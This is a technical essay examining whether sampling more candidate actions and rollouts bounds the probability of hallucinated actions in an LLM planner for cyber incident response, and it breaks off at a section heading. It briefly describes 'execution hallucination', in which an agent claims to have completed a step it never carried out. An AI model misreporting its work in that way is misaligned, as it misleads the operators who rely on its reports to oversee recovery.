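# Can more candidates and planning time bound the probability of hallucinated actions?

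## The claim and the planner it is about

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software then samples one token at a time, meaning it draws each one at random according to these probabilities, until the text is complete. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different answers.

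Developers also use language models to plan. The model reads a description of a situation and writes down an action to take. A planner generates candidate actions, evaluates them and selects one to carry out. Language models are known to hallucinate, which means they produce output that looks plausible but is wrong. A hallucination in an answer misleads the reader, but when it is in a plan, a person or a program carries it out.

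One way to reduce hallucinated actions is to sample several candidate actions, predict where each would lead, and carry out the one that looks best. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu gave a mathematical guarantee for this method in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, released as a preprint in August 2025 and presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. They claim that if the model produces a useful action at least some of the time and predicts the results of actions accurately enough, the planner can make a hallucinated choice as unlikely as anyone wants by spending more time on planning.

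### Recovery from a cyberattack as a planning problem

The setting is incident response, which means containing a cyberattack and recovering from it. Security operators still do most of this by hand, and responding and recovering takes 73 days on average, according to an industry report that Hammar and colleagues cite. Operators often follow playbooks, which are predefined rules for particular kinds of incident. Experts have to write and update the playbooks, and many of the rules are too generic to execute directly.

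Hammar and colleagues turn recovery into a planning problem by describing progress with a recovery state of six numbers, each between 0 (no progress) and 1 (complete). In one of their example incidents, alerts from a network of Windows XP servers show that one server is infected with the CryptoDefense ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, and that the server is contacting a machine the attacker controls. The reference response has six actions, which correspond to the six numbers in the state.

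| Part of the recovery state | What a value of 1 means | Action in the example incident |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The attack cannot spread | Disconnect the infected server and block traffic to the attacker's machine |
| Assessment | Operators know the scope and severity | Search network traffic for other servers contacting the same address |
| Preservation | The forensic evidence is safe | Copy the infected hard drive bit for bit |
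| Eviction | The attacker has no access and no code left on the system | Wipe the hard drive |
| Hardening | The same attack would not work again | Upgrade all servers to a modern operating system |
| Restoration | Services and user access are back | Restore the data from a trusted backup and reconnect the server |

Recovery starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ends at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). An action is any piece of text, from a single command to a long procedure, and it may move several parts at once or move one part only partway. The recovery time is the total time the actions take to execute. In one of the paper's examples, containment and assessment together take 1 minute, preservation takes 120, eviction and hardening together take 25, and restoration takes 5, for a total of 151 minutes.

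The same action can have different outcomes. For example, a malware scan may find the malicious process or miss it. Recovery time is therefore random, so the theory uses its expected value, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If recovery takes 4 more actions with probability 0.75 and 8 more with probability 0.25, the expected value is 5. The time-to-go, J(s), is the expected recovery time remaining from a state s. In the NDSS paper, J(s) assumes that the language model itself, rather than an expert, chooses every remaining action.

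### How the planner selects an action

Hammar and colleagues further trained a small language model, with 14 billion parameters, on 68,000 incidents so that it can write an action for a given state and predict the state that an action leads to. The planner combines these two abilities in a loop.

1. Sample N candidate actions from the model, given the incident description and the current state.
2. For each candidate, run M simulated recoveries, or rollouts. In a rollout the model predicts the state after the candidate action, samples a next action for that state, predicts the state after that, and continues until the predicted state is all ones.
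3. Average the lengths of the M rollouts. The average estimates how long recovery would take if it began with this candidate.
4. Select the candidate with the shortest estimate and add it to the plan.
5. Let the model predict the state after the selected action, and start again from step 1. Stop when the predicted state is all ones.

The paper illustrates a single decision with three candidates, with estimates of 4, 3 and 3. The candidate estimated at 4 is the likely hallucination. An action that achieves nothing uses a step and leaves all the remaining work to do, so its rollouts should be longer on average. The planner picks one of the two candidates tied at 3.

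A simulator is a model that predicts what an action will lead to. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates, such as a software test, a proof checker or a second language model acting as judge. Here one language model both proposes the candidates and simulates their outcomes, and the verifier is just the average length of those simulations. The paper calls this self-verification.

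A language model can at least attempt to predict the result of any action that someone can write down. Earlier planning methods for cyber defence needed a purpose-built simulator, and these tend to be narrow. CAGE-2, a standard benchmark, covers only about 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. But when the same language model both proposes actions and predicts their results, a mistaken belief can affect both steps. A model that wrongly takes the infected server for a Linux machine may propose a Linux command and then predict that the command works. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a planner that instead tests the generated response outside the language model, in a digital twin (a working replica of the network), before deployment.

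The loop above also never interacts with the real network. Step 5 replaces the state with a prediction, and each later decision in the plan builds on the latest prediction. The predicted state can reach all ones while the real server is still infected. Hammar and colleagues present the planner as decision support for a human operator and consider human oversight necessary for critical decisions.

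"Planning time" in the claim is mostly the time spent on steps 2 and 3. A rollout with five actions takes nine calls to the model (five state predictions and four further actions). With N = 3 and M = 3, as in the paper's main experiments, one decision takes 85 calls (3 for the candidates, 81 for the rollouts and 1 for the final state update). Doubling N or M roughly doubles the number of calls, although the rollouts can run in parallel on several processors.

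### Two ways to end up with a hallucinated action

The proof rests on a simple observation. If the planner selects a hallucinated action, then either all N candidates were hallucinated, or at least one was good and the planner passed it over. The two cannot happen together, so the probabilities add:

P(selected action is hallucinated) = P(all N candidates are hallucinated) + P(at least one candidate is good, but the planner selects a hallucinated one)

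If every candidate is hallucinated, the quality of the simulator makes no difference, because there is no good candidate to find. The probability of this is one minus the coverage, where coverage is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is good. Coverage depends on h, the probability that a single sample from the model is hallucinated, and on how correlated the samples' failures are. If the samples are independent, the probability that all N are hallucinated is h^N.

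If there is a good candidate among the N, the simulator's estimates have to be accurate enough to rank a useful action above the useless ones. Hammar and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, which compares the smallest improvement from any useful action with the error in the model's predictions. When the condition holds and M is large enough, the planner never chooses a hallucinated candidate over a good one, so the second term in the sum is zero.

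The split shows how far extra candidates can reduce the failure probability. Suppose a planner has 70% coverage and still picks a hallucinated candidate 10% of the time when a good one exists. Its total failure probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37. If raising N increases coverage to 99% and, generously, the 10% stays the same, the total falls to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or about 0.11. Further candidates can bring it no lower than 0.10. Raising M reduces part of the remainder, because more rollouts average out the noise in individual simulations, but it does not correct a model that is consistently wrong about what an action does. So "arbitrarily small" applies only to the case where every candidate is hallucinated, unless the condition on the simulator also holds, in which case it applies to the whole planner.

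### What counts as a hallucinated action

Both terms of the sum use the word "hallucinated", so the definition matters, and the one in the NDSS paper has a gap. Write s′ for the state after an action and E[J(s′)] for the expected time-to-go from there. Hammar and colleagues define an action as hallucinated if

J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0 for every state s other than the final one.

Under the formal definition, a hallucinated action is one that leaves the expected time-to-go unchanged, such as an attempt to patch a vulnerability that does not exist. But an action that shuts down a healthy file server is not hallucinated under this definition. If recovery needed 4 more actions before the shutdown and needs 5 afterwards, because someone now has to restart the server, the difference is −1, not 0. The definition therefore puts the shutdown in the same class as disconnecting the infected machine.

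This breaks a step in the argument. The authors define the progress gap δ as the smallest reduction in time-to-go that any non-hallucinated action brings, and they infer that δ is positive from their definition of hallucinated actions. But that definition only rules out reductions of exactly zero, so a non-hallucinated action can still have a negative reduction. The file-server action is one such case, which makes δ at most −1. Because the set of actions contains everything the model could write, it will practically always include some harmful action.

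The theorem is still true, but as written it applies to almost no real incident. Its condition requires δ to exceed a quantity that is never below zero, and a negative δ cannot do that.

The phrase "for every state" causes a similar problem. Disconnecting the infected server is useful at the start but not once it has been disconnected. Because the action is useful in at least one state, it never counts as hallucinated under the literal definition, even when repeating it doesn't reduce the time-to-go. Elsewhere, the authors refer to non-hallucinated actions "given the recovery state", which suggests that they had a state-by-state definition in mind.

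Both problems look like slips in drafting more than flaws in the idea, and the repair is easy. Call an action hallucinated in state s if it fails to reduce the time-to-go from that state:

E[J(s′)] ≥ J(s).

Every non-hallucinated action now brings a reduction above zero. If the numbers of actions and states are finite, the smallest of these reductions is also above zero, so δ > 0. In the preprint, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) make each part of the recovery state a yes or a no, which gives 64 states. The NDSS version allows any value from 0 to 1, though its proof still treats the states as a finite list. The rest of the proof holds once one equality is changed to an inequality: a hallucinated action leaves the total expected time at no less than one action plus J(s), rather than exactly that. This makes the hallucinated candidate look no better than before, so the comparison with a useful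 candidate still holds.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) have made this repair themselves. Their February 2026 paper, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, defines an action as hallucinated if it "does not reduce the expected time remaining". Its two examples are patching a vulnerability that does not exist, which achieves nothing, and shutting down a component unrelated to the incident, which makes matters worse. In their NDSS talk the same month, they informally defined a hallucinated action as one that makes no progress towards recovery, which also covers the harmful case.

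Someone who wants to repair the earlier proof should borrow only the inequality from the later paper, because its definition differs in a second respect. The later paper measures the remaining time as if all future actions were optimal, whereas J in the NDSS paper measures it as if the language model chose them. Suppose a step leads to an unfamiliar configuration from which an expert would finish in 3 actions instead of 4, but the model would take 8 instead of 6. The step is progress if future actions are optimal, but a hallucination if the model chooses them. The algorithm's rollouts follow the model's own choices, so even a perfect simulator would estimate the remaining time under those choices, and the NDSS proof bounds the error of that estimate.

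The definition and the selection rule also disagree when actions take different amounts of time. The definition compares the time-to-go before and after an action and leaves out the action's own duration, while the selection rule includes it. Suppose the time-to-go is 100 minutes. Candidate A takes 1 minute and changes nothing, for a total of 101. Candidate B takes 60 minutes and cuts the time-to-go to 50, for a total of 110. A planner with a perfect simulator selects A, the hallucinated action. Hammar and colleagues write out their proof only for actions that take equal time and describe the extension to other cases as straightforward. The example suggests that it is not, because the improvement from a useful action has to outweigh any difference in duration as well as the simulator's error. The preprint avoids the problem by counting time in actions.

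Other researchers use the same word for quite different events. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, study robot controllers that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. They call an action hallucinated if it violates physical laws or the constraints of the environment, such as by sending an arm through a solid obstacle or past the limit of a joint. They define a plan hallucination separately, as a sequence of actions that contains a hallucinated action or misses the goal. If a robot waves its arm harmlessly in the air and never completes its task, its plan is a hallucination even though none of its actions are.

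*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents built on language models, defines hallucinated actions by their cause. An action is hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes, such as clicking a button that does not exist. Hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong ones, which also include navigating to the wrong page because the agent does not know the software. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) adds execution hallucination, where an agent claims to have completed a step it never carried out. This concerns the agent's report of an action, and the closest equivalent in the recovery planner is a predicted state that shows the attack as fully contained when the real attack is still spreading.

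The table shows how the main definitions treat three kinds of action.

| Definition | Useless but harmless action | Action that lengthens the task | Action that shortens the task but breaks a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammar and colleagues, NDSS paper | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Hammar and colleagues, later paper | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
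| Soh and Lim, single action | Not hallucinated | Only if it breaks a constraint | Hallucinated |
| Soh and Lim, whole plan | Only if the plan misses the goal | Only if the plan breaks a constraint or misses the goal | Hallucinated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only if it is unfaithful to the context | Only if it is unfaithful to the context | Hallucinated if the task instructions contain the constraint |

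From here on, an action is "hallucinated", in the repaired sense, if it fails to reduce the time-to-go from the current state when the model chooses the later actions.

### Ineffective, harmful and irreversible actions

A bound on the probability of one event does not bound the probability of a different event, even when the two sound alike. A reader may well take "at most a 1% chance of a hallucinated action" to mean "at most a 1% chance that something goes wrong", which is a much stronger statement.

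In their evaluation, Hammar and colleagues count an action as ineffective if it is hallucinated or includes unnecessary steps. For example, an instruction to disconnect the infected server and reboot every printer in the building is ineffective, but it is not hallucinated because it still contains the attack and shortens the recovery. Since every hallucinated action is also ineffective, ineffective actions are at least as common, and an upper bound on the probability of hallucinated actions does not limit how often ineffective ones occur.

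The repaired definition counts actions that prolong the recovery as hallucinated, but it ignores every other kind of harm. Cutting off an entire hospital network, for example, might be the quickest way to contain ransomware, and could even be the best candidate if only recovery time is measured. According to the paper, an organisation can add other costs to the model, such as lost availability of services. That changes what J measures and therefore which actions count as hallucinated, so h, δ and the accuracy of the simulator would all need fresh estimates.

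Some actions cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, classes an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if the cost of compensating is prohibitive. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat reversibility as separate from severity, since an action that can be compensated for may still do serious harm in the meantime. They set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. They applied a five-level scale to 536 tools that AI agents can call and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts and don't measure how often agents use the tools, but they suggest that irreversible actions are not rare.

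Irreversible actions can also be the right ones. The reference plan for the ransomware incident includes wiping a hard drive, which is useful and largely recoverable once someone has made a full copy of the drive, but destroys evidence if done earlier. If the drive held the only copy of that evidence, the preservation part of the recovery state can never reach 1, and the time-to-go becomes infinite.

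The theorem assumes that the time-to-go is finite from every state, which excludes this situation. This assumption is stronger than it may look because J averages over everything the model might do later. If the model has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping the drive too early, the expected time-to-go is already infinite at the start of the incident, and the comparison between "before" and "after" that defines a hallucinated action no longer makes sense. A guarantee for incidents like this one would require defining a second event, the selection of an action that makes full recovery impossible, and gathering separate evidence about its probability.

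## Computing how many candidates are needed

The bound starts with the case where all N candidates are hallucinated. If the samples are independent, a hallucinated first candidate makes a hallucinated second one neither more nor less likely. Two hallucinated candidates in a row then have probability h × h, where h is again the probability for a single candidate, and N in a row have probability

P(all N candidates are hallucinated) = h^N.

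To bring this below a target α, solve h^N ≤ α for N. Taking natural logarithms on both sides gives N ln h ≤ ln α. Because h is less than 1, ln h is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

N ≥ ln α / ln h,

rounded up to a whole number. The table gives the result for a few values of h.

| h | Candidates for 1 in 100 | Candidates for 1 in 10,000 | Candidates for 1 in a million |
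|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.377 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 88 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 | 1,375 |

Lowering α from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million makes an all-bad set 10,000 times rarer but only triples the number of candidates. N grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so each tenfold reduction in α adds the same number of candidates, ln 10 / ln(1/h), which is about 3.3 when h is 0.5. The claim sounds so strong because a model that is wrong half the time needs just 20 candidates to reduce the chance that all of them are bad to one in a million.

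N depends much more heavily on h. A model that hallucinates 99% of the time needs 459 candidates to reduce the chance that all of them are hallucinated to even 1 in 100. An error in h also has a larger effect as N grows, because the formula raises h to the power N. With 15 candidates, an h of 0.5 instead of 0.377 makes it about 70 times more likely that all of them are hallucinated.

### Estimating h from labelled samples

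Nobody knows h in advance, so Hammar and colleagues estimate it by sampling L actions from the model, labelling each as hallucinated or not, and taking the hallucinated share. If 3 of 30 actions are hallucinated, the observed share is 0.1. But the true h could well be higher, since a model with h = 0.2 will sometimes produce only 3 hallucinated actions in 30.

The second proposition in Hammar and colleagues limits how far off the observed share is likely to be. It applies an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963:

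P(h ≥ observed share + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²L).

Here ε is a safety margin that the user chooses. The left side is the probability that the sample underestimates the true h by more than ε. The right side shrinks exponentially as L grows. It does not depend on h, so the same bound holds whatever the true h is, provided that the L labels are independent and each has the same probability h of being "hallucinated".

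To find the margin for 99% confidence, set the right side to 0.01 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 100 / 2L).

With L = 30, the number of samples in the paper's evaluation, ε is about 0.277. If the observed share is 10%, the true h could therefore be up to about 0.377. Putting this upper limit into h^N gives 5.4% for three candidates, 0.8% for five, and less than one in a million for fifteen.

The margin ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels L, so halving it takes four times as many labels. With L = 1,000 and the same observed share, ε is about 0.048, the upper limit on h is 0.148, and three candidates already bring the bound down to 0.3%.

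Hoeffding's inequality is also looser than necessary here, because it covers any quantity between 0 and 1 and allows for the most variable case, which for yes-or-no labels is h = 0.5. For these labels, one can calculate the exact binomial probability instead. If h were 0.377, a sample of 30 would contain 3 or fewer hallucinated actions only about 0.07% of the time, while the inequality only guarantees at most 1%. The exact 99% upper limit on h after finding 3 hallucinated actions in 30 is about 0.30.

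| Labels and method | Upper limit on h | All-bad probability with 3 candidates | Candidates for 1 in 100 | Candidates for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30, Hoeffding | 0.377 | 5.4% | 5 | 15 |
| 3 of 30, exact binomial | 0.298 | 2.6% | 4 | 12 |
| 100 of 1,000, Hoeffding | 0.148 | 0.3% | 3 | 8 |

The exact limit requires the same assumptions as Hoeffding's inequality and no extra labels, so there is little reason to use the looser Hoeffding limit when deriving a new bound of this kind. Neither method helps if the sample contains too many hallucinated actions. With 22 or more in 30, the Hoeffding limit exceeds 1, and adding candidates does not lower the bound.

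### What the 99% refers to

In this example, the "one in a million" probability is about the candidates in a future decision, while the 99% is about the sample of 30 labelled actions. If many people each drew 30 actions and calculated a limit this way, at least 99% of them would get a limit above the true h. The rest would underestimate h because they drew a lucky sample.

Raising N makes h^N smaller but doesn't reduce the chance that a lucky sample puts the limit below h. The whole procedure is to label 30 actions, calculate the limit, choose N so that the limit raised to the power N is at most α, and then make one decision. The probability that all the candidates for that decision are hallucinated is at most α + 0.01. For α = 0.000001, the total is 1.0001%, almost all of it from the labelling step. This total is pessimistic because it treats an underestimate of h as certain failure. If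 h were 0.5 instead of 0.377, fifteen candidates would still all be hallucinated only about 3 times in 100,000.

The 1% also does not average out over many decisions. A user normally estimates h once and relies on that estimate for every later incident, so if it is too low, it is too low for all of them.

More labels reduce this risk quickly. If the margin stays at 0.277, doubling L from 30 to 60 squares the right side of the inequality, from 1% to 0.01%. A user who cannot get more labels can choose a wider margin and use more candidates. For a total risk of one in a million, split equally between the two sources of error, 30 labels require a margin of about 0.49. The limit on h then rises to 0.59, and the planner needs 28 candidates instead of 15. Even a small sample can therefore give a strong theoretical guarantee, and the number of labels is not the main reason to doubt it.

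### The cost of planning time

Each additional candidate needs its own rollouts, so one decision takes roughly N × M times the computation of a single rollout. When k actions remain, a rollout takes 2k − 1 calls to the model. If every rollout has exactly as many actions as the plan still needs, the rollouts for a complete plan of k actions take N × M × k² calls. That is 225 calls for a five-action plan with N = 3 and M = 3, and 1,125 calls with N = 15. A plan twice as long takes four times as many calls. These calculations keep M fixed, but the number of rollouts each candidate needs depends on how noisy the simulations are. Hammar and colleagues chose M = 3 to keep the planning time reasonable on their hardware.

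Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, timed a closely related planner that also predicts security alerts. With N = 3 and M = 3, it averaged 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one A100 GPU. They call the computation required the main limitation of their approach. If the time grows in proportion to N, five candidates would take about 33 minutes and fifteen about 100.

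Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls. Hammar and colleagues found that planning time stayed nearly constant as they raised N from 1 to 4 on several GPUs. The steps within a rollout still have to run in sequence, because each uses the state predicted in the previous step. With enough processors, the 85 calls in the earlier example take about as long as 11 sequential calls: one to generate the candidates, nine for a rollout and one to update the state. The planner also has to wait for the slowest rollout, which tends to take longer when there are more rollouts.

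Testing actions outside the language model also adds delay. The planner in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* has to generate a new action and reset the replica network whenever an action fails its test. Running sessions in parallel only partly reduces this delay.

During an attack, a delay of a few minutes can be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread to other machines, as Hammar and colleagues point out. Yet the recovery time that their planner minimises includes only the time spent executing actions, not the time spent planning them. An action can also go out of date. Disconnecting one infected server is a good first step at noon, but may achieve little at 12:20 if the malware has reached three others by then.

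A simple model shows how this changes the best choice of N. Take h = 0.377 and assume that planning one action takes 4 minutes with three candidates, as in the timing by Gao and colleagues, and proportionally longer with more. Suppose also that in each minute there is a 1% chance that the situation changes enough to make the selected action useless. The probability of ending up with a useless action, even with perfect selection, is then

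1 − (1 − h^N) × 0.99^t,

where t is the planning time in minutes. This gives 9.1% for three candidates, 7.1% for four, 7.2% for five and 18% for fifteen. Beyond four candidates, the extra delay does more harm than the extra candidates do good. The 1% is invented, and parallel hardware would move the best N upwards. But whenever extra candidates take extra time and the situation can change, "arbitrarily small" stops being true of the action's usefulness at the moment someone carries it out.

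Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly in games. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares agents that respond quickly with agents that reason at length while the environment keeps changing. An agent that combined both approaches consistently outperformed either one as tasks became harder and time pressure rose. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses Tetris to argue that the right amount of reasoning changes even within one task. A model can compare placements while a piece is still high up, but has to decide quickly once the piece nears the stack. By the same logic, a recovery planner might use few candidates until the attack is contained and more afterwards, when a delay does less harm.

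Tests can also fail to measure the harm caused by delay. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) points out that evaluations that pause a game while the model responds may not predict how well it plays when the game keeps moving. The incident-response evaluation of Hammar and colleagues has the same limitation because it uses recorded logs, which stay the same however long the planner takes.

### What the calculation has assumed

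Hoeffding's inequality and the formula for N are both correct mathematics. Whether the result describes a real planner depends on six assumptions.

1. **The candidates are independent.** Hammar and colleagues state this for the L labelled actions in their proof, but not for the N candidates, where they simply write the all-bad probability as h^N. Separate random draws from the same prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed. The formula then needs the h that belongs to that particular prompt.

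2. **One h applies to every case.** Hammar and colleagues sampled their 30 actions from a range of incidents, so their estimate is an average. Putting an average h into h^N understates the all-bad probability when some incidents are harder than others. In a test of 150 generated actions, *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* found 22 failures (14.7%), ranging from 2 in 30 for some types of attack to 7 in 30 for another. Chance alone could produce a spread like this in such small groups, but the difference matters if it is real. The Hoeffding limit from all 150 actions gives 2% for three candidates, while the limit from the worst group gives 13%.

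3. **The labels are correct.** Whether an action is hallucinated depends on its effect on the time-to-go, which nobody can observe directly, so labellers have to use a substitute. In their later paper, Hammar and colleagues checked by hand which actions were hallucinated. The 150-action test used a GPT-powered coding agent with access to the reference actions, and it failed any action that made less progress than the reference. This counts some useful actions as failures, which makes the estimate of h too high. A labeller who is fooled by plausible actions makes it too low, and labelling more actions the same way does not correct that.

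4. **The planner meets the same distribution in use as in the sample.** A new type of attack, a different prompt or an updated model can all change h. So can the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, which was 0.6 in the NDSS paper. The planner also changes its own inputs, because after the first action it works from predicted states, and these may contain mistakes that the labelled sample did not.

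5. **h is below 1.** If the model lacks a fact that every useful action depends on, more samples will not supply it. Hammar and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data up to 2020 that has to respond to an attack through CVE-2021-44228, a software vulnerability discovered later. Without outside information, the model suggests only isolating the affected machine. Once someone has done that, h may be close to 1 for the step that has to fix the vulnerability. Their planner looks up threat information online before it generates candidates, which can lower h in a way that raising N cannot.

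6. **The selection always finds a good candidate if there is one.** If the planner sometimes passes over a good candidate for a hallucinated one, the probability of that comes on top of h^N, and it may rise with N, because every extra hallucinated candidate is another chance for the simulator to make a mistake.

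## Checking that the candidates do not all fail together

The formula h^N is exact for one incident and one fixed prompt, because fresh random draws from the same prompt are independent, but it is not exact for a mix of incidents.

Now suppose we pick an incident at random from a varied collection, without knowing how hard it is. The model has h = 0.05 on 90% of incidents and h = 0.95 on the other 10%, so h averages 0.14. If the first candidate is hallucinated, the chance that the incident is hard rises from 10% to 68%, and the chance that the second candidate is also hallucinated is 66%, not 14%. The two draws still don't influence each other, but both depend on the difficulty of the incident.

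Even for one incident, each candidate must be a fresh random draw. With a fixed random seed or a temperature of zero, the software produces practically the same text every time, so N candidates are no more useful than one. If the model lists ten different actions in a single response, each action depends on the ones before it. This dependence may help or hurt, but h^N no longer gives the probability that all ten are hallucinated. Ten near-identical candidates from fresh draws are not evidence of dependence, because a model that puts 95% of its probability on one wrong action will mostly repeat that action.

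Everything in the prompt also counts as fixed, including retrieved threat information and predicted states. If either is wrong, all N candidates start from the same mistake. The formula still holds, but h is higher for the faulty prompt.

### What an average h can guarantee

Across a mix of cases, the probability that all N candidates are hallucinated is E[h^N], which is calculated by raising each case's h to the power N and then averaging the results. A bound based on a pooled h is calculated by averaging first and then raising the average to the power N, so it is too small whenever h varies.

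This follows from Jensen's inequality, which concerns functions that curve upwards, as h^N does for N ≥ 2. Write m for the average of h. The tangent to the curve at m never rises above the curve, so for every h

h^N ≥ m^N + N m^(N−1) (h − m).

Averaging both sides over all cases removes the last term, because h − m averages to zero, and leaves E[h^N] ≥ m^N. The two sides are equal only if every case has the same h. For N = 2, the difference between them is the variance of h.

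There is also a limit in the other direction. Since h is at most 1, h^N is at most h, and therefore

m^N ≤ E[h^N] ≤ m.

The all-bad probability reaches the upper end when a share m of the cases has h = 1 and the rest have h = 0. So someone who knows only the average h can guarantee only that the all-bad probability is at most m, however many candidates the planner samples. In the earlier example with 3 hallucinated actions among 30, the Hoeffding limit on h was 0.377. If the 30 actions came from 30 different incidents, the guaranteed limit on the all-bad probability for a new incident of the same kind is 37.7%, whether N is 3 or 15. The figures of 5.4% for N = 3 and less than one in a million for N = 15 require every incident to have the same h.

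Labelling one action from each of a thousand more incidents would not show whether every incident has h = 0.14 or 14% of incidents have h = 1 and the rest have h = 0, because single labels look the same in both cases.

The table compares the pooled formula with the actual all-bad probability for three mixes.

| Mix of cases | Average h | Pooled formula, 10 candidates | Actual, 10 candidates | Actual, 100 candidates |
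|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with h = 0.05, 10% with h = 0.95 | 0.14 | 3 in a billion | 6.0% | 0.06% |
| h spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 95% with h = 0.1, 5% with h = 1 | 0.145 | 4 in a billion | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the first mix, the probability that all ten candidates are bad is actually 0.9 × 0.05^10 + 0.1 × 0.95^10, or about 6%. That is 20 million times the pooled figure, and practically all of it comes from the hard incidents, where ten candidates in a row fail 60% of the time. The all-bad probability eventually falls exponentially, but at the slow rate of the hard incidents. Reaching one in a million takes 225 candidates, while the pooled formula gives 8.

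In the second mix, the average of h^N is the area under the curve h^N between 0 and 1, which is 1/(N + 1). This falls as a power of N rather than exponentially. Reducing the average to one in a million takes 999,999 candidates instead of 20, and in the third mix no number of candidates is enough.

### Why coverage follows power laws

The even spread is a special case of the Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to h^(a−1) (1 − h)^(b−1), and a = b = 1 gives the even spread. For any positive a and b,

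E[h^N] = a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+N−1)/(a+b+N−1).

Each factor is the probability that the next candidate is hallucinated, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors climb towards 1, because every failure makes it more likely that the case is a hard one. For large N the product is approximately

Γ(a+b)/Γ(a) × N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The exponent b describes how thinly cases are spread near h = 1. With b = 1, ten times as many candidates make an all-bad set ten times rarer. With b = 0.35, they make it only 2.2 times rarer.

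Researchers observed power laws like this in experiments before anyone had explained them. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem and found that coverage kept growing over the whole range. The negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the all-bad probability when that probability is small, fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. This was puzzling because the probability that independent attempts at a single problem all fail should decrease exponentially with the number of attempts.

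Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both are true. They found the exponential decline on each individual problem. The power law appears only in the average, because a few problems have such low success rates that they account for most of the failures left after many attempts. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates p near zero scales as p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. The Beta formula above is one example.

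One apparent exception supports their explanation. In a separate experiment on jailbreaking (getting a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse), one model's results improved faster than any power law. Repeated attempts succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there were no nearly impossible cases.

The measured exponents are small. Schaeffer and colleagues list exponents between 0.194 and 0.370 for the Pythia models, a family of older open models, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Halving the failure probability takes about 6.5 times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.370 and about 36 times as many at 0.194.

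*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compares the pooled formula with results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that solves an average problem in the same set 27% of the time. The formula treats every problem as equally hard, so it gives a probability of 0.73^10, or 4%, that all ten attempts fail. The measured success rates for the individual problems give 39%. Most of the gap comes from 44 of the 128 problems, which the model almost never solves. Current models would solve most of these problems at the first attempt, but the same kind of gap appears on any set of tasks that a model finds partly easy and partly very hard.

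### Cases where h equals 1

As N grows, h^N goes to zero for every h below 1 and stays at 1 for h = 1. The average E[h^N] therefore approaches π, the share of cases on which the model never produces a useful action. If all the other cases share one value of h, the average is π + (1 − π)h^N. Adding candidates can therefore make the probability that they all fail arbitrarily small for any one incident with h below 1, but not for the mix of incidents that a planner meets if π is above zero.

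Sampling cannot show that π is zero. If h = 1, ten thousand samples would all fail, but that result is also compatible, at 99% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,200. The difference hardly matters for a planner limited to ten candidates, because all ten would almost certainly fail either way.

Problems that many models all fail give some evidence of how common such cases are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, from small open models up to the strongest public ones of June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). All 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed on the same 5 of 63. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 systems had resolved.

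These figures suggest that some very hard cases remain even when the candidates come from dozens of different sources. They don't prove that any model has h = 1, because each of the 175 systems contributed only one attempt per issue. Some of the shared failures may also come from faults in the answer key or the tests, since a wrong key fails every model.

The answer format also affects how often all the candidates fail together. Chen gave a set of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. When the questions were multiple-choice, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same 10 questions. A guess among a few options is sometimes right, which keeps h away from 1, but a planner that writes its actions as free text doesn't have this protection.

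### The same problem in conventional software

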